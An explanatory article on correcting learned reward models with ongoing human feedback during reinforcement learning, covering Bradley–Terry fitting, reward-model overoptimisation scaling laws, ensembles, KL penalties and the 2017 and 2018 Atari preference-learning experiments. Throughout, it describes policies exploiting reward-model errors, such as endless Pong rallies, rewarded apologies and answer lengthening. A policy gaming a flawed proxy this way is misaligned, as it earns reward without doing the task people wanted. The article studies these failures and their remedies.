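# Correcting learned reward functions with ongoing human feedback during reinforcement learning

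## Why a reward learned before training is only partly right

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, that rates the result. The agent picks actions using its policy, now usually a neural network, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. This works well when someone can write a formula for the reward, as with the score of a game. Nobody has a formula for a well-cleaned table or a helpful answer, and agents trained on a rough formula often earn a high reward without doing the job.

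Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the reward formula with human judgments. People compare samples of the agent's behaviour and pick the ones they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the agent then learns to maximise the reward model's output. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern form of RLHF to 2011 work on learning from preferences. RLHF later became a standard step in training chat assistants.

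A reward model is a proxy for what people want, and developers can fit it only to behaviour that people have seen. The trained agent behaves differently from the agent that produced those samples. If people gave all their judgments before training (offline feedback), the agent ends up maximising the reward model's score in situations that nobody judged.

### From comparisons to a reward

Most systems ask people for comparisons rather than scores, because people give comparisons more consistently. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people two video clips of an agent, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. People could also call the clips equally good or decline to compare them, and each such answer is one label.

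To get from labels to rewards, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for extracting scores from pairwise contests. Write r(A) for the estimated reward summed over clip A. The model's probability that a person prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = exp r(A) / [exp r(A) + exp r(B)]

Only the difference between the two sums matters. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives about 73%, and 3 gives about 95%. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other.

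Fitting the reward model means choosing r to minimise the cross-entropy loss

loss = − Σ [ μ(A) log P(A over B) + μ(B) log P(B over A) ]

where the sum runs over all labelled pairs. If the person chose A, then μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0; for a tie, both are ½. The loss is low when the model gives high probability to the choices people made, and a confident wrong prediction costs most. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so that a few slips would not distort the fit.

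With this loss, a pair affects the learned reward only through the differences between its two clips. If both clips show the same event, the reward for that event cancels out. A reward model can therefore fit every label and still have no usable estimate of the reward for an event if no pair compares a clip that shows the event with one that doesn't.

### Two meanings of "online"

The word "online" causes a lot of confusion here. A reinforcement learning algorithm is online if the current policy keeps generating new behaviour and learns from it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the usual algorithm for RLHF on language models, is online in this sense. But the reward model that scores the new behaviour can still be frozen, with no updates since training began.

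Online feedback means that people judge the current policy's behaviour during training and the reward model is updated as their answers arrive. PPO with a frozen reward model is online reinforcement learning with offline feedback, because the new samples add to the agent's experience but carry no new information about what people want. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, warns that in this case the policy's responses gradually move away from the data used to train the reward model, and the scores become miscalibrated or easier to exploit.

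### How optimisation finds the errors

The earliest labels come from poor behaviour, for want of anything better to show. Christiano and colleagues' system began with clips from an untrained, randomly initialised policy. Training then changes how often the agent visits each situation and takes each action there, which is its occupancy distribution. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, define the discounted version as

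η(s, a) = Σ γᵗ P(the agent is in situation s and takes action a at step t)

with the sum over all steps t. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. The expected total reward of a policy is then simply Σ η(s, a) R(s, a), summed over situations and actions. Put an estimate R̂ in place of the true reward R, and the error in that total is

Σ η(s, a) [ R̂(s, a) − R(s, a) ]

The error in the learned reward R̂(s, a) should be small for the states and actions that the early policy visited often, because the labels come from there. Elsewhere the error may be large, which does no harm as long as η(s, a), the frequency with which the policy visits them, is close to zero. But training raises Σ η(s, a) R̂(s, a), and one way to raise it is to shift η towards states and actions where R̂ is much too high. The policy can therefore move to where the reward model was already inaccurate,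 even if the model has not become any worse.

Christiano and colleagues attributed the problem to the "nonstationarity of the occupancy distribution", meaning that the states a policy visits change as it trains, and called the resulting estimate a partial reward. The same problem occurs in language models. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that gave high scores to responses containing apologies, which the policy could then exploit. In an older example, if longer answers are better throughout the labelled data, a reward model may score length itself, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers well past the point where this helps.

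### An invented game of Pong

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. A player who lets the ball past concedes a point, and the first to 21 points wins. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an untrained agent moves its paddle at random, scoring in 1 of every 1,000 clips of its play and conceding in 1 of every 3. A person compares 500 random pairs of these clips. She prefers clips in which the agent scores to uneventful ones, and uneventful ones to clips in which it concedes.

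The chance that exactly one clip of a pair shows a conceded point is 2 × ⅓ × ⅔, or 4/9, so about 222 pairs differ in conceding. The chance that exactly one clip shows a point scored is 2 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.002, so about one pair differs in scoring. The remaining 277 or so are ties.

The simplest reward model subtracts c for each point conceded and adds s for each point scored. Because the labels are consistent, minimizing the loss alone would make c and s grow without limit, so practitioners add a penalty on large values. With a penalty of 5(c² + s²), and assuming that nobody concedes in the one scoring pair, the fit gives c ≈ 2.2 and s ≈ 0.05. The value of c is much larger because 222 pairs push it up against the penalty, while only one pair does so for s. If we rescale the rewards so that conceding a point subtracts 1, scoring a point adds about 0.02, when it should add 1.

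| Behaviour | True reward | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Game lost 0–21 | −21 | −21 |
| Endless rally | 0 | 0 |
| Game won 21–10 | +11 | about −10 |

The 21 points scored in the won game add less than half a point to its predicted reward, while the 10 conceded points count in full. An agent that maximises this prediction will keep the ball in play for ever and make no attempt to win. (Christiano and colleagues saw real agents do this in Pong when all the labels came from the start of training.)

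Ordinary testing would not catch the mistake. On new pairs of clips from the random agent, the fitted model would predict nearly every choice correctly, because clips that differ at all nearly always differ in points conceded. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes more generally that held-out accuracy on comparisons does not guarantee good behaviour once the policy has changed the distribution of outputs. Testing the model only on the agent's final behaviour, the rally, would also miss the mistake, because the rally's predicted and true rewards are both 0.

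### What fresh labels bring to light

Suppose the person goes on judging clips while the agent trains. How much this helps depends on the direction of the error.

Suppose the paddle happened to be at the top edge of the screen in many of the preferred clips, so the learned reward includes a bonus for that position. Training then drives the paddle to the top edge. The next batch of clips has many in which the paddle stays there while balls go past it. The person prefers better clips to these, and the bonus shrinks. Nobody had to suspect the error in advance, because training led the agent to the overvalued behaviour, which then appeared in the clips the person compared.

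The same correction does not happen for scoring, which the model undervalues. The agent's clips now show rallies, and a comparison of two rallies is a tie, so 500 such comparisons leave s unchanged. The model can correct s only after the agent scores by accident. If the rallying agent scores in 1 clip out of 50, then 500 new pairs will include about 20 in which one side scores, and adding them to the old data raises s from 0.05 to about 0.7. The agent then has a reason to score, so the next batch will contain more scored points. If the rally has settled into a perfectly repeating loop, however, there will be no such pairs, and another 5,000 labels would change nothing. Feedback on current behaviour exposes what the reward overvalues, but correcting what it undervalues also requires the agent to explore.

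To address this problem, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) built ReQueST, described in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. The system generates hypothetical behaviour and asks a user to label it before any agent acts on the reward. Some queries maximise the predicted reward, to catch behaviour that the model wrongly rates as good. Others look for low predicted reward, disagreement among several reward models, or novelty, which maximising reward does not itself encourage.

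In one test, an agent had to reach a goal near one corner of a square and avoid a trap near the opposite corner. Training runs started on the goal's side and test runs on the trap's side. A baseline that collected labels only on the agent's own training runs never learned that the trap was bad, and its agent failed in 75% of test runs. ReQueST's agent never entered the trap. The users were simulated, and Reddy and colleagues had designed the task to expose this problem, so the 75% failure rate demonstrates the mechanism but is little evidence of how often such failures happen in practice.

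The same test shows that fresh labels expose an overvalued behaviour only if the agent reaches it. The baseline's reward model wrongly treated movement past the goal, towards the trap, as good. This overvaluation persisted because the agent rarely got that far from its training start.

### Measuring the damage with a gold reward

With human judges, it is hard to measure how much true reward an agent loses this way, because nobody observes the true reward directly and estimating it takes many labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this problem by replacing the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They treated its scores as the true reward and called them the gold reward.

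Gao and colleagues used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers from a language model, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. Then they optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the proxy score is still rising while the gold score falls.

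For reinforcement learning, this curve fitted the gold score:

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

R is the gold score, set to zero for the starting policy. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the current policy and the starting one. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The coefficient α describes how much gold reward the policy gains per unit of distance, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. R peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). At about 2.7 times that distance, the policy scores no better than when it started.

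Gao and colleagues chose this form after trying several, and they note that it cannot be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. They also studied best-of-n sampling, a simpler kind of optimisation that samples n answers from the policy and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The curve there was d(α − βd). They interpret the β term as mainly the result of the policy leaving the region covered by the proxy's training data, but they did not measure this separately.

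With larger proxies, α hardly changed and β fell smoothly, so the peak came later and higher. A larger policy made surprisingly little difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Making four passes over the same comparisons did not improve the gold score, whereas making one pass over four times as many improved it a lot. This suggests that the small proxies lacked information rather than training time.

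The curve can also be used to predict the effect of refreshed feedback. Iterated RLHF splits the distance d into k equal legs and trains a new reward model on new labels before each one. If α and β stay the same from leg to leg and the distances add up, the final gold score is β d log k higher than with a single leg, so each doubling of k adds the same amount. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they expected it to fail for very short legs. By their account, new rounds also do not reduce the part of the shortfall caused by ordinary noise in the proxy.

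Gao and colleagues' experiments used older GPT-3 models as policies and labels without noise, and a gold model cannot reproduce the cases where people's labels misstate what they want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train no separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted these results, but a plain quadratic in d fitted them about equally well, so the evidence for the curve's overall shape is stronger than the evidence for the formula's logarithm.

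Optimising an imperfect proxy does not always make the true reward fall. Karwowski and colleagues optimised proxies in thousands of small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. Their proxies were mixtures of random rewards and were not learned from human labels, so the figure does not carry over to RLHF. The result does show that maximising an imperfect proxy is often safe, and that the difficulty is not knowing beforehand when it is.

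Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the policy's KL divergence. The intuition comes from picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve, where each further improvement requires many times more draws. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √log M fitted the peak gold score closely. Plain log M fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels.

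If the law is right, collecting many more labels in advance helps little. A 500-fold increase, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises √log M by only about 40%. But the proof assumes that whoever chooses the pairs has no information about the rewards, as in offline feedback. It does not cover online feedback, where earlier labels shape the policy and the policy supplies the next pairs. Aouad and colleagues leave such adaptive collection to future work. They also picked or reweighted sampled answers and did not train a policy.

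### Safeguards that need no new labels

Practitioners have three common ways of limiting the damage with the labels they already have. The most widespread is the KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from a fixed reference policy, usually its own starting point. For a prompt q and an answer a, the agent receives

R̂(q, a) − λ log [ π(a given q) / π_ref(a given q) ]

where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the current and the reference policy give to the answer, and λ sets the size of the charge. This keeps the policy near behaviour that people have judged. In the invented Pong game it would keep the agent near random play, so the penalty makes sense only when the starting policy is already decent, as a pretrained language model is. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the gold score at a given distance was the same with the penalty as without it. The penalty merely made the policy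 settle sooner, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Whether a KL penalty makes fresh labels unnecessary for chat assistants is still in dispute.

Early stopping ends training before the gold score starts to fall. It is hard to know when to stop because the proxy score keeps rising after the gold score peaks. Either someone measures the true reward during training, which requires new human judgments, or the developer needs a theoretical guarantee. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that provably avoids the drop.

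An ensemble is a set of reward models whose disagreement is a sign that their scores may be wrong. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways. Taking the mean still lets one badly wrong model pull the score up. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest of the five scores, and uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean.

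Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-reward set-up but deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong. Under PPO, both cautious rules for combining reward models reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty (λ = 0.01) eliminated the remaining overoptimisation without visibly reducing performance. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimisation required a penalty 20 times as large and reduced performance considerably.

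That is good evidence against errors that differ from one reward model to the next, but not against gaps in the data that all the models share. The penalised fit in the Pong example has only one solution, so five copies of it would all assign a scored point the value 0.02, and their agreement would look like confidence. Where reward models disagree about unfamiliar behaviour, the cautious rules lower its score, which further discourages the agent from whatever the labels have undervalued.

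## Atari games and simulated robots, 2017: labels at the start against labels throughout

The agents that rallied endlessly in Pong came from a side experiment. Christiano and colleagues, a joint team from OpenAI and DeepMind, mainly wanted to know whether people without technical training could teach a deep neural network a complicated task at a reasonable cost. Their system collected labels throughout training. To see how much each part of the system mattered, they ran six ablations, experiments that each remove or change one part. One of the six collected every label at the start.

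The tasks were seven Atari games and eight simulated robotics problems, such as making a one-legged robot hop or a four-legged one walk. Each has a known reward, which the team hid from the agent and used only to measure results. Atari games display the score, so the team blacked out that part of the screen. Episodes also tend to end when a robot falls over or a player dies, and an agent can learn what to avoid from these endings, so the team removed those signals too. The agent could then learn what it was supposed to do only from the labels.

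### Three processes at once

The system runs three processes side by side:

1. The policy plays, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the total reward that the reward model predicts.
2. A second process picks pairs of clips from this play and shows them to a person.
3. A third fits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far.

The first process sends clips to the second, the second sends labels to the third, and the third sends updated reward-model parameters back to the first. No process waits for the others, so the policy trains on the newest available reward model, and the person may be judging clips from a slightly older policy.

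In *learning from human preferences*, an independent reproduction on GitHub, the playing process passes on a clip only when the queue is empty and discards the rest, because clips are easy to generate. Labels take human effort, so the program never drops one, and the labelling process pauses if necessary until the label has gone through.

The choice of clips is partly automatic. The system draws ten times as many candidate pairs as the person will see, from the agent's latest play, and has three separate reward models predict the person's choice for each pair. It then shows the pairs on which the three disagree most. Christiano and colleagues called this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. (Later work on robots looked much harder at which behaviour to label.)

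### Training on a reward that keeps changing

Reinforcement learning normally assumes a fixed reward, but here the reward for the same move can change during training. The team chose policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly from its recent play, because other researchers had used them successfully with changing rewards.

They also had to keep the agent exploring. Trust region policy optimisation, the algorithm used for the robot tasks, limits how far each update can move the policy and relies on that limit to preserve some variety in the agent's actions. This may not be enough when the reward changes, because the agent can settle into a habit that earned a high reward early on and then hardly ever try an alternative that would now earn more. So the team added an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping the choice of actions random. They set it to 0.01 on every robot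 task except a swimming one, where they used 0.001. The extra exploration also makes it easier for new labels to correct rewards that are too low.

The reward is the average output of an ensemble of three reward models. Each model trains on its own random resample of the labels. The system puts the models' outputs on a common scale before averaging them, then rescales the average because comparisons don't fix the reward's overall level. To prevent overfitting, the system sets aside 1/e (about 37%) of each model's data for validation and adjusts the penalty on large weights to keep the validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

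The assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time changes the Bradley–Terry probability P into

0.9 P + 0.05

The model now never gives either clip more than a 95% probability of being preferred, however far apart their predicted rewards are. A single mistaken label can therefore add at most −log 0.05, or about 3.0, to the loss. Under the plain formula, a mistaken label on two clips whose predicted rewards differ by 10 would add about 10, and training would distort the reward model a good deal to reduce that loss.

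For Atari, the reward model trains on only the most recent 3,000 labels. Otherwise the many old labels would outweigh the new ones, which are the only ones about the agent's new behaviour.

### More labels early, fewer later

The system starts with a batch of labels on a randomly initialised policy: 500 for each Atari game, and a quarter of the total for each robot task (175 out of 700). The labelling rate then falls as training goes on. For the robots, the rate after T frames, relative to its starting value, is

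2·10⁶ / (T + 2·10⁶)

This gives half the starting rate at 2 million frames and a quarter at 6 million. For Atari the rate is roughly

5·10⁶ / (T + 5·10⁶)

and the system lowers it in steps, every 5 million frames. It reaches a half at 5 million, a fifth at 20 million and an eleventh at 50 million.

Christiano and colleagues call this "label annealing". It collects many labels at the start because a policy first trained on a nearly random reward may pick up bad habits it never loses. For the same reason, the Atari reward model makes 200 passes over its opening labels before the policy starts training. Some labels are collected later because early ones carry no information about behaviour the policy has yet to develop.

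A schedule of this shape supplies the same number of labels each time T plus the constant doubles. An Atari run lasted 50 million steps. If we treat a frame as a step, smooth out the schedule and assume that the total of 5,500 labels includes the opening 500, about 1,450 of the other 5,000 arrive in the first 5 million steps, another 1,450 in the next 10 million and another 1,450 in the 20 million after that. The last 15 million steps get the remaining 650 or so. This suits an agent whose behaviour changes quickly at first and slowly later much better than one that discovers a new strategy at step 45 million.

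Under the same assumptions, the 3,000-label buffer drops the last of the 500 opening labels by about step 16 million, and by the end of the run it contains no labels from before step 8 million. The reward model could in principle lose information that is clear only in clumsy early play, such as how bad it is to miss the ball, though the team does not report seeing this.

### What the labels achieved, and what they cost

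The team also ran many experiments with simulated labels instead of human ones, where a program always picks whichever of two clips has the higher true reward. On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 labels did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, and agents trained with 1,400 simulated labels slightly outperformed them both. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward is easier to learn from because it gives credit to behaviour that usually comes just before success. One reviewer for NIPS (2017), the conference that published the paper, was not satisfied with this explanation and asked for a more rigorous analysis.

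Human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated labels to equally efficient, depending on the robot. They did clearly better only on the four-legged Ant, apparently because people were instructed to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

Atari was harder. With simulated labels collected throughout training, the games came out as follows:

| Game | Compared with training on the true score |
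|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Equal or close, even with 3,300 labels |
| Seaquest, Qbert | Close in the end, but slower to learn |
| Space Invaders | Never equal, though often past the first level |
| Breakout | Never equal; a score of 20, or 50 with enough labels |
| Enduro | Hard to learn either way |

The team gave each game one run with 5,500 human labels. In most games the result was similar to that with 5,500 simulated labels or slightly worse, and often about as good as with 3,300 simulated labels. Qbert and Enduro were clear exceptions. In Qbert the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. In Enduro, a driving game, the agent trained on human labels did better than one trained on the true score with a comparable algorithm. An agent acting at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so the score gives it almost nothing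 to learn from, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In *Learning through human feedback*, a blog post about the project, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote that the system "failed to work at all" in games like Qbert and Breakout. For Breakout, that is hard to reconcile with the scores in the paper, unless they meant the run with human labels.

The system also learned behaviours for which nobody had a reward function. With 900 labels from one of the researchers, a simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), this took less than an hour of the researcher's time, while the robot practised for about 70 hours in simulation. The team also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and judged the resulting flip much less elegant. In Enduro, about 1,300 labels taught an agent to drive level with other cars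 instead of passing them, but changes in the background still confused it, even with labelling throughout training.

A typical comparison took a person 3 to 5 seconds, and each task needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. For Atari, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36, based on five hours of work at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for a day of computing. The 5,500 pairs contained 11,000 clips, or about five hours of play. The agent played for over 900 hours, so people saw roughly half a percent of what it did.

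At these prices, convenience is a better reason than saving money to prefer labels collected in advance. Labelling current behaviour requires people to work while the agent trains, so the contractors booked slots in a shared spreadsheet, and the server sometimes ran out of clips to show them. When one contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule, the hopping robot's progress became irregular. The team suspected that uneven labelling also hurt the Atari runs by concentrating labels on a narrow range of situations.

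### The same labels, all at the start

In an ablation the team called "no online queries", the reward model received all its labels before the policy began to train, so every comparison was between clips of the untrained agent. All the labels were simulated. On the robot tasks, the team gave each version of the system 700 labels and averaged five runs. On Atari, they averaged three runs and compared 5,000 labels given at the start with 5,500 spread over training.

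"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports "poor performance" for the offline version, which used only labels collected at the start of training. For example, in some Pong runs the agent avoided losing points but didn't score any, and its rallies repeated the same sequence of events over and over.

The results differed because the labels described different behaviour, not because 500 were missing. With labels spread over training, 3,300 were enough to match or nearly match an agent trained on Pong's true score, but with 5,000 at the start the agent could still end up in an endless rally.

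Only the longer version of the paper includes Christiano and colleagues' explanation that the shift in occupancy leaves the agent with a partial reward. The conference version gives just the Pong example and the same practical conclusion, that feedback should be interleaved with learning.

Leike and colleagues, who also co-wrote the paper, describe the failure a little differently. They stress that the reward model can overestimate reward where it has had no feedback, and they say the Pong agent treated rallying as better than either winning or losing a point. The reward model might therefore have overvalued rallying, undervalued scoring, or both. The GitHub reproduction suggests that overvaluing rallies is possible. Labels continued throughout that run, and the learned Pong reward seemed to include a small bonus each time the agent hit the ball. That agent still learned to play, but a similar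 bonus could distort play more when the reward model has had almost no examples of points being scored.

The remedy depends on which error occurred, since new clips of rallies can help remove a bonus for hitting the ball but cannot raise the value of scoring. The published results don't show which it was, because the team measured how well the policies played, not how closely the learned rewards matched the true ones. Another NIPS reviewer asked that question.

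### Which tasks should suffer most

The paper presents the ablation as a set of learning curves for each task, with no table of final scores. The text describes an offline failure in only one game, Pong. For the other tasks, readers can infer where the authors' explanation predicts trouble by considering what behavior an untrained agent would show.

Enduro looks like the worst case for labels collected only at the start. Random driving rarely overtakes anyone, so a simulated judge would call almost every pair of clips a tie, and the reward model would learn almost nothing about the goal of the game. But simulated labels also worked poorly in Enduro when they were collected throughout training, so the gap between the two versions could be small simply because both do badly.

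In Space Invaders and BeamRider, an agent that fires at random will hit some enemy ships and lose some of its own. The opening clips therefore show both good and bad outcomes, so labels collected only at the start should do less harm. Breakout is similar at first, because a randomly moving paddle sometimes returns the ball and breaks a block. The risk in these games is that later stages contain situations unlike any in the early clips.

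Collecting labels only at the start should cause even fewer problems for the simulated robots. Their rewards depend smoothly on positions, distances and speeds, and even a flailing robot moves a little to the right in some clips and a little to the left in others. A reward model that has learned "further right is better" from small movements may well extend this correctly to large ones, but it may not, since a neural network's predictions are unreliable far outside its data. This reasoning is no substitute for results, but it suggests that Pong is an unusually vivid example and perhaps not a typical one, because the random agent sees one event constantly and another almost never.

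### How far the ablation reaches

Three runs per game is very few, particularly when the failure occurs in only some of them. One agent stuck in a rally can greatly lower the average, and another three runs might have given a noticeably different curve. It is also unclear whether the 3,000-label buffer operated in the offline runs. If it did, their reward models lost 2,000 of the 5,000 labels once continuous training began, and the comparison was less even than it looks.

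The simulated labels probably make offline feedback look worse than it would with people. When neither clip contains a point, the program declares a tie. A person might prefer the clip in which the paddle follows the ball, much as people in Enduro rewarded progress towards overtaking. The reward model could have learned something about good Pong from such judgments, even if it saw only random play. However, the team instructed contractors to judge only events they saw in the clip, which limits how often a labeller would make such judgments. People also make mistakes, and the ablation was not run with human labels, so it doesn't show how these effects balance.

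The policy also had no KL penalty, so the result does not transfer directly to language models, which start from a policy good enough for such a penalty to make sense.

On Atari, the standard system gathered about 9% of its labels at the start, and the ablation gathered all of them then. For anyone planning to collect labels, the biggest gap in the evidence concerns schedules between these two. The team did not try gathering half the labels at the start, or stopping at step 20 million. The ablation is good evidence that labelling only random play can be a bad idea, but it doesn't show how long labelling has to continue.

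Later work supports the general conclusion. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Abramson and colleagues in which agents performed better, sometimes better than humans, when the reward model was improved over repeated rounds rather than trained once offline.

The support for label annealing is weaker. The GitHub reproduction collected labels at a constant rate, used a single reward model and chose its pairs at random, yet it still trained one agent to play Pong and another to keep level with the cars in Enduro. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, compared several schedules using a later algorithm called PEBBLE and a simulated teacher that makes no mistakes. Asking the same number of questions in every session worked better than the rule-based schedules that varied the number. These results concern how to spread labels over training, so they don't weaken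 the case against purely offline labels.

The open-source library `imitation` lets users choose between a constant feedback schedule and two others. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) still asks for feedback more often at the beginning and gives a reason that Christiano and colleagues did not: longer gaps between later updates give the agent time to adapt to each new version of the reward, and the next clips are more informative.

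## Atari with demonstrations, 2018: a head start, and what happens when the reward is frozen

In each Atari game, Christiano and colleagues' (2017) system used its first 500 labels on clips of random play. Random play almost never scores in Montezuma's Revenge, so nearly all of those labels would be ties. To address this, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, had an expert game tester record three to nine episodes of each game, and the agent learned to imitate them before anyone compared any clips. Labelling then continued throughout training, as it had in the 2017 system.

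The team, from DeepMind and OpenAI, added demonstrations for two reasons. An agent that explores at random, guided only by preferences, encounters too few kinds of situations for the comparisons to be very useful. Comparisons also convey only a few hundred bits of information per hour of a person's time.

### Imitate, label, fit, repeat

Training goes as follows:

1. The agent trains on the demonstrations alone.
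2. The agent plays, and an annotator compares 500 pairs of clips from this play, each clip about 1.7 seconds long.
3. The reward model trains on these labels.
4. The agent trains on the demonstrations again, this time with the rewards that the reward model assigns to them.
5. The main loop runs for 500 rounds. In each round the agent plays 100,000 steps with the reward model held fixed, the annotator labels new pairs, and the reward model trains on all the labels so far.

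The learning algorithm, deep Q-learning from demonstrations, estimates the total future reward that follows each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Step 4 is there because the algorithm can't make sensible estimates for the demonstrations until a reward model exists. An extra term in the loss keeps the estimate for the expert's action above the estimates for all other actions.

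The demonstrations stay in the agent's memory and the extra term still applies until training ends. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) warns that an agent may otherwise forget or never use information found only in the demonstrations. When Ibarz and colleagues phased out the extra term, scores rose in Enduro, where the expert was poor, and fell in games like Montezuma's Revenge, where the demonstrations were essential.

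The setup was simpler than in 2017. The team used one reward model instead of three and picked pairs at random, because picking them by disagreement had not helped and had slowed the updates. They kept every label instead of only the latest 3,000. Human annotators labelled pairs in batches about every six hours, or 12 rounds, so the agent could play over a million steps between corrections.

### Labels that nobody had to give

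In some runs, a program matched each of the 1,000 clips in the 500 opening pairs with a random clip from the demonstrations and recorded the demonstration as better. This added 1,000 labels without taking any of the annotator's time.

The invented Pong example failed because hardly any pair compared a clip with a scored point to a clip without one. These automatic labels provide such comparisons by matching an expert's clips, which contain points, keys and opened doors, with clips from a much weaker player. They raised scores in Montezuma's Revenge, Hero and Private Eye, the three games that Ibarz and colleagues had added because they are hard to explore.

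The program assumes that the expert always plays better, which is sometimes false. In Breakout, the best tactic is to tunnel through the wall of bricks and bounce the ball around behind it. The expert never did this, and the automatic labels lowered the agent's score. The labels made little difference in most other games.

### What the demonstrations saved

The full schedule had 6,800 labels, with 500 at the start and the other 6,300 at a falling rate over 50 million steps. Three smaller schedules divided both numbers by 2, 4 and 6, for totals of 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. The team ran each schedule on nine games, with and without demonstrations, three times per setting. Most runs used labels simulated from the true score.

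The team estimated that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. The clearest case is Q\*bert, where the shortest labeling schedule with demonstrations beat the full schedule without them. The full schedule of 6,800 labels takes about nine hours at the paper's rate of 750 labels an hour. The shortest takes an hour and a half, plus 1.4 hours to record the Q\*bert demonstrations, so it used about two-thirds less human time. A fifth of the recordings, usually a single episode, helped a good deal, and half of them worked about as well as all.

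This accounting treats an hour of expert play as equal to an hour of a contractor's clicking, which favors demonstrations. Outside video games, demonstrations can take more effort. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), people who corrected a robot by moving it by hand rated the physical demand at 31.7 on average, compared with 3.8 for people who answered preference queries.

The table shows average scores for the full schedule with automatic labels, next to those of the expert and of the same algorithm trained on the true score.

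| Game | Expert | Learned reward | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues point out that comparing the last two columns is unfair because the labels covered less than 1% of what the agent did. Still, the agent with the learned reward scored higher in Pong and Private Eye. It also beat the expert's average in Pong, Enduro and Breakout, though Ibarz and colleagues claim superhuman play only for Pong and Enduro.

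Adding preference labels to demonstrations improved on pure imitation in every game except Private Eye (the paper's abstract counts seven games out of nine, its results section eight). In Private Eye, a detective game in which points are rare, the agent trained with preferences did much worse than one that only imitated the expert. A likely reason is that most pairs there are ties, so the reward model has little to learn from, but the agent still maximises the model's output and drifts away from the expert's play. Automatic labels prevented most of the drop in performance.

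In Seaquest, the agent had a different problem and never learned to surface before its submarine ran out of air. One reason is that a comparison records only which option is better, not by how much, so a choice between 10 points and 11 produces the same label as a choice between 10 and 100. The reward model can learn the difference only from other pairs that happen to fall in between. Although the labels were online and free of mistakes, they did not show the agent that rescuing divers is worth far more than shooting enemies.

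### Human labels that taught a different game

The team repeated the runs with demonstrations but no automatic labels, using contractors as annotators. In most games the results resembled those with simulated labels. Human labels gave better results only in BeamRider, and clearly worse results in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

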